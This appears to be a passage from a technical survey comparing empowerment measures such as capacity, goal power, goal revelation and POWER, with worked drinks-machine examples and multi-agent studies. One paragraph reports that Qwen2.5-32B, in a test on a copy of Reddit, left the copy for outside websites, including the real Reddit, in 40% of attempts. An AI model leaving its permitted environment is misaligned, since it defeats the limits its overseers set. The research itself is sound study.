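Capacity empowerment and goal power are both measured in bits, but a bit of one is not equivalent to a bit of the other. On the noisy drinks machine, where each button delivers the intended drink with probability 0.9, capacity is 0.531 bits and goal power at exponent 1 is 0.848 bits. No general formula converts one into the other, but several theorems bound one measure in terms of another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the longest series of such bounds, using a quantity they call goal revelation.

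### Goal revelation

Suppose an observer watches someone use the drinks machine and tries to work out which drink the person wanted. Goal revelation is the average amount the observer learns:

I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s),

where G is the person's goal and ξ is the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows s. With N equally likely goals, revelation can't exceed log₂ N. On the noisy machine the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and still has 0.469 bits after seeing the drink, so goal revelation is 0.531 bits.

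Goal revelation is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever they want. It also doesn't measure whether they get what they want. If someone secretly swapped the wires behind the two buttons, an observer who knew about the swap would learn as much as before about what the person wants, though the person would usually get the wrong drink.

### The chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

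B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s).

The first quantity, B, is a lower bound calculated from goal power. The second is goal revelation. The third is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, given how the person actually behaves across all their possible goals. This makes it a closed-loop form of effective empowerment. The fourth is closed-loop capacity over the whole trajectory.

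The person keeps one goal, which the robot can't see, for a fixed number of steps. Everyone observes the full state. The first inequality also requires that all N goals are equally likely, that no trajectory fulfils two of them, and that none is already fulfilled at the start. Where one trajectory could otherwise fulfil two goals, such as visiting the kitchen and visiting the garden, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first place the person reaches. Someone who wanted to visit the garden but walked through the kitchen first then counts as having failed, which weakens the lower bound.

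The proof has four steps.

1. **Guess the goal.** The observer guesses whichever goal the trajectory fulfilled, or a fixed default if it fulfilled none. When the person pursues goal g, this guess is right at least as often as the person attains g. The overall chance of a correct guess is therefore at least the average capability. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power ζ ≥ 1 can't increase it, so the chance is also at least Σ C(s, g)^ζ / N, which equals 2^I(s)/N, where I(s) is goal power.
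2. **Apply Fano's inequality.** If the observer guesses wrongly with probability e, the remaining uncertainty is at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1). Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin with bias e and covers whether the guess is right. The other term covers which of the remaining N − 1 goals is the true one if it is wrong. Subtracting this from log₂ N, with e = 1 − 2^I(s)/N, gives the floor B. If e is no better than blind guessing, B is zero.
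3. **Apply Massey's converse.** Massey showed that a message can't get through a channel with feedback at more bits than the directed information from inputs to outputs. Here the goal is the message and the actions are the inputs. The world responds to what the person does, not to what they want, so the goal can affect the trajectory only through the actions.
4. **Maximise.** Capacity is the highest directed information that any way of behaving could generate. The person's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so it can't generate more.

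Step 3 needs Massey's result because the person reacts to events. For example, a coin lands at random, and a person with a favourite side then says "won" or "lost". The favourite can't be inferred from the coin alone, but it can be inferred with certainty from the coin and the remark together. The usual theorem for mutual information assumes that the trajectory and the goal are independent once the actions are known, which is false here.

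For the noisy machine at exponent 1, 2^I/N is 1.8/2 = 0.9, so e is 0.1. With two goals, log₂(N − 1) is zero, so the floor is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. All four quantities in the chain are equal here, so no higher floor is possible from the same information.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through a variant in which a failed press delivers neither drink. The observer then learns the goal nine times in ten and otherwise learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Directed information and capacity are also 0.9 bits. The floor stays at 0.531 bits, because goal power doesn't depend on what happens when a press fails.

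The exponent also affects the floor, which drops to 0.30 bits at exponent 2 and 0.16 bits at exponent 3, although the machine and the person are the same. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require an exponent above 1, so their version of goal power gives a weaker guarantee than the capabilities themselves would support.

### Where the bits go

The quantities differ in the original drinks machine, which has reliable tea and coffee buttons and four equally likely goals. Suppose that someone who wants soup or hot chocolate, which the machine doesn't have, tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons.

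| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Floor from goal power | 0.21 |
| Goal revelation | 0.5 |
| Directed information | 1 |
| Capacity | 1 |

The coin tosses account for the half bit between goal revelation and directed information, because they affect which drink comes out but are unrelated to the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this goal-blind influence, and it disappears when each goal leads to a definite course of action. The remaining gap, between directed information and capacity, is zero here, but adding the six lamps would widen it to 2 bits without changing the other three quantities, provided nobody presses the new buttons.

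The observer started with 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal, and 1.5 remain. Half a bit remains because people who want soup behave exactly like people who want hot chocolate. The other bit remains because a cup of tea may come from someone who wanted tea or from someone who tossed a coin. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the remaining uncertainty always divides into these two parts, and that revelation can't exceed the entropy of the distinct behaviours. For example, if a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, watching can reveal at most 1 bit.

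### A floor for overlapping goals

The first floor depends on how well people would do if they pursued each goal, which a record of what they actually did may not show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second one, the satisfaction floor, that uses two averages from interaction logs and allows goals to overlap. P is the proportion of interactions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. K is the average number of goals that an interaction fulfils, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Then

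I(G; ξ | s) ≥ P log₂[P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)].

K/N is the chance that an interaction would fulfil a goal picked at random, so the formula compares how often a goal is fulfilled when pursued with how often it would be fulfilled by chance. The proof keeps only one bit from each interaction: whether it fulfilled the goal. Mutual information measures how far real pairs of goals and trajectories differ from randomly matched pairs, and discarding detail can't increase that difference.

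Suppose a service has eight possible goals, an average interaction fulfils two of them, and users attain their goal 80% of the time. The success rate expected by chance is 25%, and the floor is 0.96 bits. If the success rate fell to 50%, the floor would be 0.21 bits, and at 25% it would be zero. Below 25% the floor rises again, reaching 0.42 bits for a service that never gives users what they want, because systematic failure also gives some information about the goal. Anyone monitoring the floor therefore has to check that the success rate, P, is above the chance rate, K/N.

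The comparison with luck corrects a fault in goal power. The machine with no buttons that always gives tea has 2 bits of goal power, but its satisfaction floor is zero because every interaction fulfils all four of its overlapping goals. The satisfaction floor can also be tighter than the first floor. For the machine that delivers nothing one time in ten, it is 0.65 bits instead of 0.531.

The logs must record what each user was trying to do, and someone has to judge whether each interaction fulfilled each goal. The theorem also assumes equally likely goals, so if most users want tea, the averages have to be reweighted so that every goal counts equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor the power that users retain, not for training, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt that measurement. For monitoring, P and K are more informative separately,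 because P shows directly how often people succeed.

### When goal power is larger than capacity

In the chain, a quantity derived from goal power is at most capacity. Heitzig and Potham prove what looks like the opposite. Their Proposition 3 concerns a person who acts once and makes no mistakes, with a goal family that contains exactly one goal for each possible outcome. At exponent 1,

log₂ Σ max P(s′ | a) ≥ E,

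where the maximum is over actions a and the sum is over outcomes s′. The left side is goal power, because a person who makes no mistakes attains each goal with the best chance that any action offers.

The proof divides each best chance by their sum, Z, which gives a probability distribution q over the outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under q, so every action's distribution of outcomes is within log₂ Z bits of q, using the same distance as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Capacity is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all these distributions, so it can't exceed log₂ Z.

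For the noisy machine, Z is 1.8 and goal power is 0.848 bits, which is more than the capacity of 0.531 bits. This is compatible with the chain because the floor on capacity is the value that steps 1 and 2 compute from goal power, here 0.531 bits. When both theorems apply, capacity is at least this computed value and at most goal power.

The second theorem applies less often than the first. The inequality can fail when some outcomes aren't goals, as with the six lamps, which raise capacity above goal power. It can also fail at higher exponents. If each button works only seven times in ten, capacity is 0.12 bits and goal power at exponent 2 is −0.03. Heitzig and Potham prove a version for any exponent of at least 1, but it replaces capacity with

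max [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)],

which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about the result of a known action. Since their own axioms exclude exponent 1, the plain inequality covers only a limiting case of the measure they recommend.

The result also fails under bounded rationality, because the proof requires the person to attain each goal with the best available chance. Suppose both buttons are reliable but the person presses the wrong one one time in a hundred. Capacity is still 1 bit, but goal power at exponent 1 falls to 0.986.

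The chain still holds despite such mistakes because it starts from how the person actually behaves. If one press in a hundred is wrong, the floor and goal revelation are both 0.919 bits, while directed information and capacity are both 1 bit. The mistakes account for the 0.081-bit difference, which is influence unrelated to the person's goal.

Heitzig and Potham conjecture, as they did in 2025, that similar inequalities hold for a suitable goal family when the person acts many times. Without discounting and at exponent 1, one version follows from Proposition 3 if we treat each complete policy as a single action and each possible course of events as a separate goal. But hardly anyone wants one exact course of events, so a version with ordinary goals would be more useful.

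### Reachable states and POWER

POWER, the average optimal reward over a distribution of reward functions, is also related to capacity. The connection is the number of states an agent can reach, whose logarithm is capacity in a deterministic world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, proves a ceiling for independent rewards drawn from the same distribution X:

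POWER(s, γ) ≤ (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) E[max of n_t draws from X], summed over t ≥ 1,

where n_t is the number of states the agent can reach in exactly t steps. At best, the agent is always in the most rewarding state it could have reached by then.

The two railway networks show that this bound can be loose. Both have two reachable places at every step, so with uniform rewards the upper bound is 0.67. The network with the junction reaches it, but the other reaches only 0.62 at γ = 0.5.

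Turner also conjectures two floors. For the first, let m be the number of states that the agent can be sure of reaching in exactly t steps and can't reach at any other time. With w = (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), the conjecture is

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − w) E[X] + w E[max of m draws from X].

This has a short proof when rewards are independent. Suppose the agent goes to whichever of the m states has the highest reward, ignoring the rewards along the way. Its choice depends only on the rewards of those m states, and it visits none of them at any other step, so the rewards at the other steps average E[X].

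The second conjecture replaces m with 2 to the power of the t-step capacity, for any deterministic world with an absorbing state, which an agent can never leave. The thesis infers this from the first conjecture. However, capacity counts every state the agent can reach in t steps, while m excludes those it can also reach at other times.

This difference produces a counterexample. Suppose an agent in a hallway can enter either of two rooms and must then alternate between them forever. It can start in the better room but has to spend every other step in the worse one. For uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, the thesis's formula gives this world a POWER of 0.556, which is below the conjectured one-step floor of 0.583. The world has no absorbing state, but adding one that the agent can't reach satisfies the condition and leaves both numbers unchanged. The second conjecture is therefore false as written.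 Requiring the absorbing state to be reachable would exclude this example, but the revised conjecture would still need a proof.

For certain channels with memory, *Directed Information* (2026) interprets the capacity with feedback as the highest average reward in a decision problem, where the reward at each step is the information transmitted. This capacity is the best value for one particular reward, whereas POWER averages the best values for many rewards, so the result doesn't show how to derive either measure from the other.

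### What a bound permits

One-step capacity can be converted exactly to POWER in a deterministic world as γ approaches zero. In that limit, the lower and upper bounds that Turner proved coincide, and POWER depends only on the number of states one step away. With uniform rewards it equals 2^E/(2^E + 1), where E is the one-step capacity in bits, so a capacity of 1 bit gives a POWER of 0.67 and 2 bits gives 0.80. The formula no longer holds once the agent cares about later steps that its first choice constrains, as on the railway without the junction.

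In other cases, one measure sets only a minimum for another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a robot maximising goal power maximises a guaranteed minimum of goal revelation, not goal revelation itself. Suppose a machine that delivers nothing one time in ten is replaced by one that delivers the wrong drink one time in twenty. At exponent 1, goal power rises from 0.85 to 0.93 bits and the guaranteed minimum rises from 0.53 to 0.71 bits, but goal revelation and capacity both fall from 0.90 to 0.71 bits. Someone who knew only the two goal-power scores could work out that capacity was at least 0.71 bits after the replacement, but not whether it had risen or fallen.

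## How differently do the measures value the same change?

The bounds between the measures are loose enough that a single change can raise one measure and lower another. Five changes to the drinks machine show how far the measures can diverge.

### Five changes to one machine

The machine starts with a reliable button for tea and another for coffee. The goal family contains tea, coffee, soup and hot chocolate. Change X adds six coloured lamps, and change Y adds soup and hot chocolate. The other three changes are:

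- Repair: the buttons used to deliver the wrong drink one time in ten, and now they never do.
- Trade: the coffee button now lights a lamp instead, and two more buttons light lamps of other colours.
- Swap: someone secretly switches the wires behind the tea and coffee buttons.

Some measures also depend on what the person does. Suppose the person is equally likely to want each of the four drinks. They press the button for the drink they want if there is one, and otherwise toss a coin to choose between the two original buttons. They know about every change except the swap.

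| Change in | X | Y | Repair | Trade | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity empowerment | +2 | +1 | +0.47 | +1 | 0 |
| POWER | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.13 | 0 |
| Number of possible outcomes | +6 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment | 0 | +1 | +0.47 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Goal revelation | 0 | +1.5 | +0.23 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Goal power (exponent 2) | 0 | +1 | +0.30 | −1 | to minus infinity |
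| Subsumption | gain | gain | gain | not comparable | no change |

Here POWER gives every outcome, including each lamp, an independent reward between 0 and 1. Goal power does not include discounting. With only one person, Heitzig and Potham's population aggregate is goal power multiplied by a constant.

Capacity and goal power both start at 1 bit. Subsumption counts both X and Y as gains but doesn't rank either above the other.

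The rows can be compared by how they order the five changes, but not by the sizes of their numbers. Capacity and POWER give the same order because this version of POWER attaches a reward to every outcome. Effective empowerment and goal revelation share a different order. Goal power matches that second order except for the swap, which is a loss only under goal power.

The trade raises capacity by 1 bit and lowers goal power by 1 bit. This can happen only because the old and new machines are incomparable, meaning that each can do something the other can't. One can deliver coffee, and the other can light lamps.

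### How much is reliability worth?

The repair does not change the number of possible outcomes, because both drinks were possible before it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* makes a similar objection to measures of harm based only on which states remain reachable. Suppose a stranger takes over the machine and presses a button at random for each customer. A customer may still get either drink, so the number of possible outcomes stays at 2. But capacity falls from 1 bit to 0, and goal power falls from 1 bit to −1.

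Measures of variety show the same weakness in tests of language-model agents. On the customer-service tasks in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, the more capable models made fewer distinct requests to their tools. An agent's reward had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the variety of states it visited and +0.71 with its effective empowerment.

Even measures that account for reliability can disagree about which improvements in it matter most. Suppose the owner of two drinks machines can improve only one of them. Improving the first would raise the share of button presses that deliver the right drink from 50% to 60%. Improving the second would raise it from 90% to 100%.

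| Gain in | From 50% to 60% | From 90% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity empowerment | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Goal power (exponent 2) | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| POWER | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At 50% the two buttons do the same thing, and at 60% they are still hard to tell apart by their results, so capacity barely rises. Goal power is a logarithm, so its gain depends on the proportional improvement, which is larger for the worse machine. POWER rises linearly with the chance of success, and customers who know which drink they want gain ten percentage points from either improvement.

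### The toggle board

Unreliable buttons are still related to drinks, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which capacity is much higher in a situation where a person can't attain any goal.

A human stands in a hallway that leads to four rooms and contains a board of seven switches. Each goal is to enter a particular room. On each of three turns, the human can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot either locks the doors and lets the switches work, or opens the doors and freezes the switches.

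When the switches work, each turn has eight distinguishable results, because either one of the seven switches changes or nothing does. Three turns therefore give 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits. When the doors are open, the human either enters one of four rooms on one of the three turns and stays there, or remains in the hallway throughout. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

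| | Switches work | Doors open |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, whole trajectory | 9 | 3.70 |
| Capacity, final state only | 6 | 2.32 |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0 | 1 |
| Goal power | minus infinity | 2 |

The original 2005 formula, which counts only final states, therefore gives the same ranking. The ranking would also stay the same if the human could walk from room to room. The human could be in only five places on each turn, so capacity with the doors open would still be below 7 bits.

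Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that having one more switch than goals is enough to produce this ranking over any number of turns. The gap also grows with the number of turns. A fourth turn would add 3 bits with the switches working but 0.39 bits with the doors open.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that even if the human used the switches to signal which room they want, goal revelation could rise to 2 bits at most, far below the 9 bits of capacity. The signal also wouldn't open any doors, because this robot doesn't respond to it.

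Effective empowerment seems to avoid the problem only while the human keeps trying the doors. Trying locked doors has no effect on anything, so effective empowerment is 0 bits with the switches working, compared with 2 bits with the doors open. If the human gives up and starts flipping switches at random, effective empowerment can rise to 9 bits.

Something similar happened with the language model Qwen2.5-32B in a test on a copy of Reddit. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* reports that in 40% of its attempts the model left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit. It did poorly on the tasks, but its estimated effective empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3.

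### The scrambled interface

Irrelevant switches don't affect goal revelation, but it doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any interface scrambled so that pursuing one goal produces the result that pursuing another used to produce. Goal revelation depends on the set of results that the different goals lead to, and scrambling changes which goal leads to which result without changing that set.

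In one numerical example, an interface for two goals delivers the intended result with probability 0.9 and otherwise delivers nothing. If someone swaps the two results, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the chance of attaining either goal falls from 0.9 to 0. Therefore, no formula that uses only goal revelation can guarantee any chance of success.

The chance falls to zero only because a failed attempt delivers nothing. If failures delivered the other drink, as on the noisy drinks machine, a person would still have a 10% chance of getting the right drink after a swap. Goal power at exponent 2 would then drop from 0.70 to −5.64 bits.

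This result also assumes that the person doesn't adapt. Suppose they gradually learn the new arrangement, and consider the share of their presses that follow it:

| Share of presses that follow the new arrangement | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining the goal | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Capacity empowerment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Goal revelation | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
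| Goal power (exponent 2) | minus infinity | −3.30 | −1.30 | −0.13 | 0.70 |

Once the person has fully learned the new arrangement, the swap has done no lasting harm, and every measure has its original value. Capacity stays constant throughout, so it doesn't reflect the temporary harm while the person is learning. Goal revelation falls during the first half of learning, even though the person improves throughout. It reaches zero when they press the right and wrong buttons equally often, because the result then gives no information about what they wanted.

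How quickly people adapt to scrambled controls depends on how the controls are scrambled. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) asked 12 people to steer a cursor with a mouse while software rotated its movements by some angle. At random angles, people often set off in the wrong direction, swung back and forth around the target or got stuck at the edge of the screen. A complete reversal was easier because people could understand it and move the mouse the opposite way.

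Reddy and colleagues also observe that shuffling a keyboard's keys doesn't change how much information each keypress conveys to the computer. They therefore add a second quantity to their score, the mutual information between the current state and the user's command. They assume that people give more random commands when an interface confuses them. Goal power reflects the shuffling without this assumption, but calculating it requires a list of goals and an accurate model of how the person pursues them.

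### When a larger menu lowers goal power

A person can also fail to get what they want when the interface works perfectly. For Heitzig and Potham's error-prone chooser, who makes more mistakes with a longer menu, the scores with the rationality parameter β at 2 are:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Capacity and effective empowerment | Goal revelation | Goal power (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
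| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2.58 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 4.32 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Going from 6 options to 20 raises capacity by 1.74 bits and lowers goal power by 0.44. Effective empowerment also rises by 1.74 bits, because a mistaken choice affects the world as much as a correct one. Goal revelation falls, because mistakes make it harder to infer what the person wanted.

The fall in goal power depends on the exponent. At exponent 1, goal power keeps rising as the menu grows, from 1.84 bits at 6 options to 2.49 at 20. Twenty goals with a 28% chance each then count for more than six goals with a 60% chance each. Heitzig and Potham's axioms exclude exponent 1, but someone who doubts those axioms can also doubt that the longer menu is worse.

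Goal power also depends on how the menu presents its options. Suppose the 20 options are grouped into four categories of five, and the person picks a category and then an option within it, with β at 2 for both choices. The chance of picking the right option rises from 28% to 46%, and goal power at exponent 2 rises to 2.09 bits, almost twice its value for the menu of six. Capacity stays at 4.32 bits however the options are arranged. In this model, the case for organising a long menu is therefore at least as strong as the case for cutting it.

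### How often do the measures disagree?

The toggle board and the scrambled interface were designed to make the measures disagree. To compare the measures in more ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, for a total of 50,000 states. In each state, a person chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve the goal they have.

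They compared capacity, goal revelation and the lower bound on revelation that they calculate from goal power at exponent 1. In these environments, the bound ranks states in the same order as goal power. The rank correlation was 0.751 between capacity and revelation, 0.619 between revelation and the bound, and 0.581 between capacity and the bound. The correlation is the share of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Even capacity and the bound, which have the lowest correlation, therefore agree on about 79% of pairs.

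Capacity and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the bound in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. When the best state differed between measures, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest bound was in the top tenth of states for revelation in 88.2% of environments.

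The design favours agreement between the measures, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome is a goal, so the simulation has nothing like the lamps or the switches, and its interface is not scrambled. The person makes no mistakes and acts only once. The measures therefore differ mostly in how they treat uncertain results, and that alone is enough to make them disagree on about a fifth of pairs. The simulation covers only exponent 1, so the figures could differ at exponent 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend.

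Agreement was also lower in larger environments. The correlation between capacity and revelation was 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments have far more outcomes, most of which nobody wants, so the correlation there is probably lower still.

### Five causes of disagreement

The measures agree in one simple case, where one person who makes no mistakes chooses once among k actions. Each action leads with certainty to a different result, and each result is a separate, equally likely goal. Capacity, effective empowerment, goal revelation and goal power then all equal log₂ k bits. Each cause of disagreement removes one of these conditions.

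| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | If a sensor can't tell the six lamps apart, X adds 0.58 bits of capacity instead of 2 |
| Goals | If each lamp is also a goal, X raises goal power to 3 bits instead of leaving it at 1 |
| Reliability | Capacity gains more from improving the better of two machines, and goal power from improving the worse |
| Behaviour model | Going from 6 to 20 options raises capacity but lowers the goal power of an error-prone chooser |
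| Distribution | One person's gain can raise the sum of everyone's scores while another person's loss lowers the minimum |

Even a single measure can give conflicting results depending on which moment is chosen as the outcome. Reddy and colleagues analysed recordings of people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with an assistant that prevented crashes by overriding many of their commands. The mutual information between a command and the next moment of the game correlated negatively with success, but the mutual information between a command and the end of the game correlated positively, because a player who hasn't crashed can still influence where the craft lands.

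The behaviour model includes what people know. If the drinks machine gains a soup button that nobody tells the person about, capacity rises from 1 bit to 1.58, but the person's goal power stays at 1 bit if they never press it. Their own estimate of their capacity doesn't change either, because an agent's estimate depends on its model of the world, as Salge and colleagues note.

Evidence can settle some of these disagreements, for example by showing whether people know about the soup button or how often they choose wrongly from a long menu. But evidence alone can't determine whether a 70% chance of reaching each of two goals is better than being certain of reaching one, or how much one person's loss should count against another's gain.

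Researchers who study women's empowerment in poorer countries have a similar problem. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, describe a newly married Nepalese woman whose husband suggests she leave university and stay at home with their future child. One could call this disempowering, because she would depend on his income, or empowering, because she would not have to combine childcare with her studies. They argue that such disagreements rest on different facts, theories and values, and that averaging the measures doesn't resolve them.

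The trade on the drinks machine supports their argument. Capacity rises by 1 bit and goal power falls by 1 bit, so the average change is zero, although the person has lost coffee and gained three lamps. Gram and colleagues recommend choosing one main measure, stating its assumptions, and using the others to check how much the result depends on those assumptions.

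## What happens when each agent maximises its own empowerment?

Two agents can use the same measure and still conflict, because each applies it to itself. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives two small examples that use one-step capacity empowerment.

Ann and Ben stand outside a bathroom that holds one person. While it is empty, each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. If Ben goes in, he can still stay or leave, but Ann can do nothing until he comes out, so her empowerment falls to zero. An empty bathroom is best for the pair, but each is safer inside, because whoever is inside keeps 1 bit whatever the other does. Both therefore have a reason to get in first.

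If the bathroom were instead a well that nobody could climb out of without help, both agents would do best by staying out, so they would have no conflict. But if Ben had already fallen in, Ann would still have 1 bit of empowerment because she could pull him out or leave him there, and rescuing him wouldn't increase it.

The common measure lets Ann predict which states Ben will seek. Whether those states suit her depends on the environment.

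### One agent's actions are another's noise

Agents can also reduce each other's empowerment by acting at the same moment. Suppose Ann and Ben each control a switch for the same staircase lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever Ann does, and her capacity is zero. If he leaves his switch alone, her capacity is 1 bit.

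Information theorists have two standard models for such situations. In a multiple-access channel, several senders share one receiver, such as when Ann and Ben both watch the same lamp. In an interference channel, each sender has its own receiver, which also picks up the other senders' signals, such as when two pairs of people talk in the same room.

The staircase lamp shows how much the agents' habits matter:

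| How Ann and Ben set their switches each minute | Capacity of each | Effective empowerment of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both always leave them down | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose "up" 12% of the time | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| They take turns by the clock | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, Ben leaves his switch down in even minutes while Ann chooses freely, and they swap roles in odd minutes. This coordination gives each of them a capacity of 1 bit half the time and 0 bits otherwise, an average of 0.5 bits, compared with 0 when they toss coins.

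In the top row, each agent could decide whether the lamp is on, as long as the other keeps still. They can't both use that control at once, so two agents that maximise capacity could end up protecting an ability that neither uses.

### What coordination adds

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, study which pairs of information rates two agents can attain together. Let A and B be their actions, R the result, and C a signal that both can see, such as a clock. The rates r_A and r_B must satisfy

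r_A ≤ I(A;R|C), r_B ≤ I(B;R|C) and r_A + r_B ≤ I(A,B;R|C).

The attainable pairs of rates form the capacity region. For the staircase lamp, the two rates add up to at most 1 bit. The agents can divide that bit however they like if they have a clock. Without one, a single agent can still have the whole bit, but an equal split gives each only 0.21 bits.

Taking turns doesn't help in every channel. Suppose the lamp follows the switches when they agree and comes on half the time when they disagree. If both agents choose at random, each sends 0.19 bits. If they take turns, each averages only 0.16 bits, because an agent can send at most 0.32 bits while its partner keeps still. In this channel, a shared signal only lets the agents reach some unequal splits.

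Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents on a line. Each could step left, step right or stay, but they couldn't occupy the same cell. When the agents started side by side, coordination raised their combined capacity from 2.5 to 2.58 bits. With one empty cell between them, it rose from 2.92 to 3 bits, and with two empty cells it stayed at 3.17 bits. When the agents couldn't choose to stay, coordination added nothing at any of these distances.

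They then sampled many channels in which each agent has two actions and there are four possible results. Coordination never more than doubled the pair's capacity, and searches with other numbers of actions found no exception, but exceptions exist. Suppose two people each type a number from 1 to 15, and a screen shows the number if they match and stays blank otherwise. If they coordinate, they can produce any of 16 results, which is 4 bits. If they choose independently, they get less than 1.6 bits, because the more numbers they use, the less often they match.

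Those 4 bits overstate what the two people control, because they need a shared signal to tell them which number to type. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that such a signal adds nothing to the pair's total after subtracting the information in the signal. In the number game, whoever writes the list that both people follow has most of the 4 bits. An agent that controls both keyboards has all 4.

### When is company useful?

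In the cases described so far, a second agent has been at best harmless. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, looked for conditions under which two agents gain from each other's presence. They put two agents with L-shaped bodies on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. The bodies couldn't overlap, and their size varied between runs. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's, through noisy sensors. Capdepuy et al. calculated one-step capacity for an agent that ignores its current sensor reading when it acts.

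Neither collisions nor information about the other agent raised capacity on its own. With both, capacity rose but stayed below 0.02 bits. In other runs, it fell again once the bodies were so large that the agents could hardly move.

An obstacle can help a lost agent by serving as a landmark. In Capdepuy's thesis, Ann stands somewhere on a loop of six cells and doesn't know where. If she is alone, no sequence of steps leads to a predictable cell, so her capacity is zero. If Ben occupies one cell and never moves, she can walk left or right until she bumps into him, and so choose which side of him she ends up on. That choice is worth at least 1 bit. But if Ann knows both positions from the start, Ben only blocks her way, so a better sensor could remove the benefit of company in this experiment.

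Crowds showed a similar trade-off. When agents moved at random around a grid, capacity was highest at medium density, because an agent in a sparse crowd had little around it to sense and an agent in a dense crowd could barely move.

### Swarms of selfish agents

Capdepuy and colleagues next let the agents pursue empowerment. They placed 1,000 agents on a 100 × 100 grid, each with a sensor that counted the agents in the surrounding 7 × 7 square. Each agent used statistics from all earlier moves to find which reachable sensor reading had the highest capacity, then moved to get that reading. The researchers updated the statistics, and so the agents' behaviour, after every million moves.

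The agents formed dense clusters, some ringed by other agents, as well as stripes, evenly spaced holes and groups that expanded and contracted. None of the structures lasted. Each new structure changed how the agents' actions affected their sensors, which changed the behaviour that had produced the structure.

These patterns look organised, but they do little for the agents. In a later version with a more detailed sensor, Capdepuy compared three kinds of behaviour:

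| Behaviour of the 1,000 agents | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| Move at random | 0.40 |
| Each maximises its own capacity | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| All follow the rule that a search found best for the group | 1.38 |

An agent that moves to a better position may trap its neighbours, and their moves may trap it. Under the group rule, the agents instead formed one long line that wound across the whole grid.

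A smaller model with two states shows the conflict more exactly. One state gives Ann more control and the other gives Ben more. In Ann's state, Ben can choose an action that leaves her with 0.28 bits of capacity or one that leaves her with 0.12. The more damaging action also raises the probability of moving to Ben's state by 10 percentage points when Ann is trying to stay. In Ben's state, Ann has the corresponding choice. At the only Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, both choose the damaging action and average 0.06 bits each. If both refrained, they could have about 0.15 bits each.

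When the same state is best for both agents, selfishness does less harm but still doesn't guarantee a good result. A second model of this kind has four equilibria, ranging from 0.16 to 0.50 bits per agent. In a larger model, two climbers can help each other up a mountain, and the top gives the most control because a climber there can descend to any level. A search that improved each climber's own capacity in turn cycled through solutions such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits per climber. Maximising the sum of their capacities usually led to 1.55 bits each. Capdepuy suggests that the selfish climbers may have looked too few steps ahead to see the value of helping, though the search method may also have contributed.

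### Pendulums and flocks

These early studies used grids and short lists of actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the idea to continuous movement by treating the agents as an interference channel. For a single variable with normally distributed noise, an agent's capacity is

E = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + I)),

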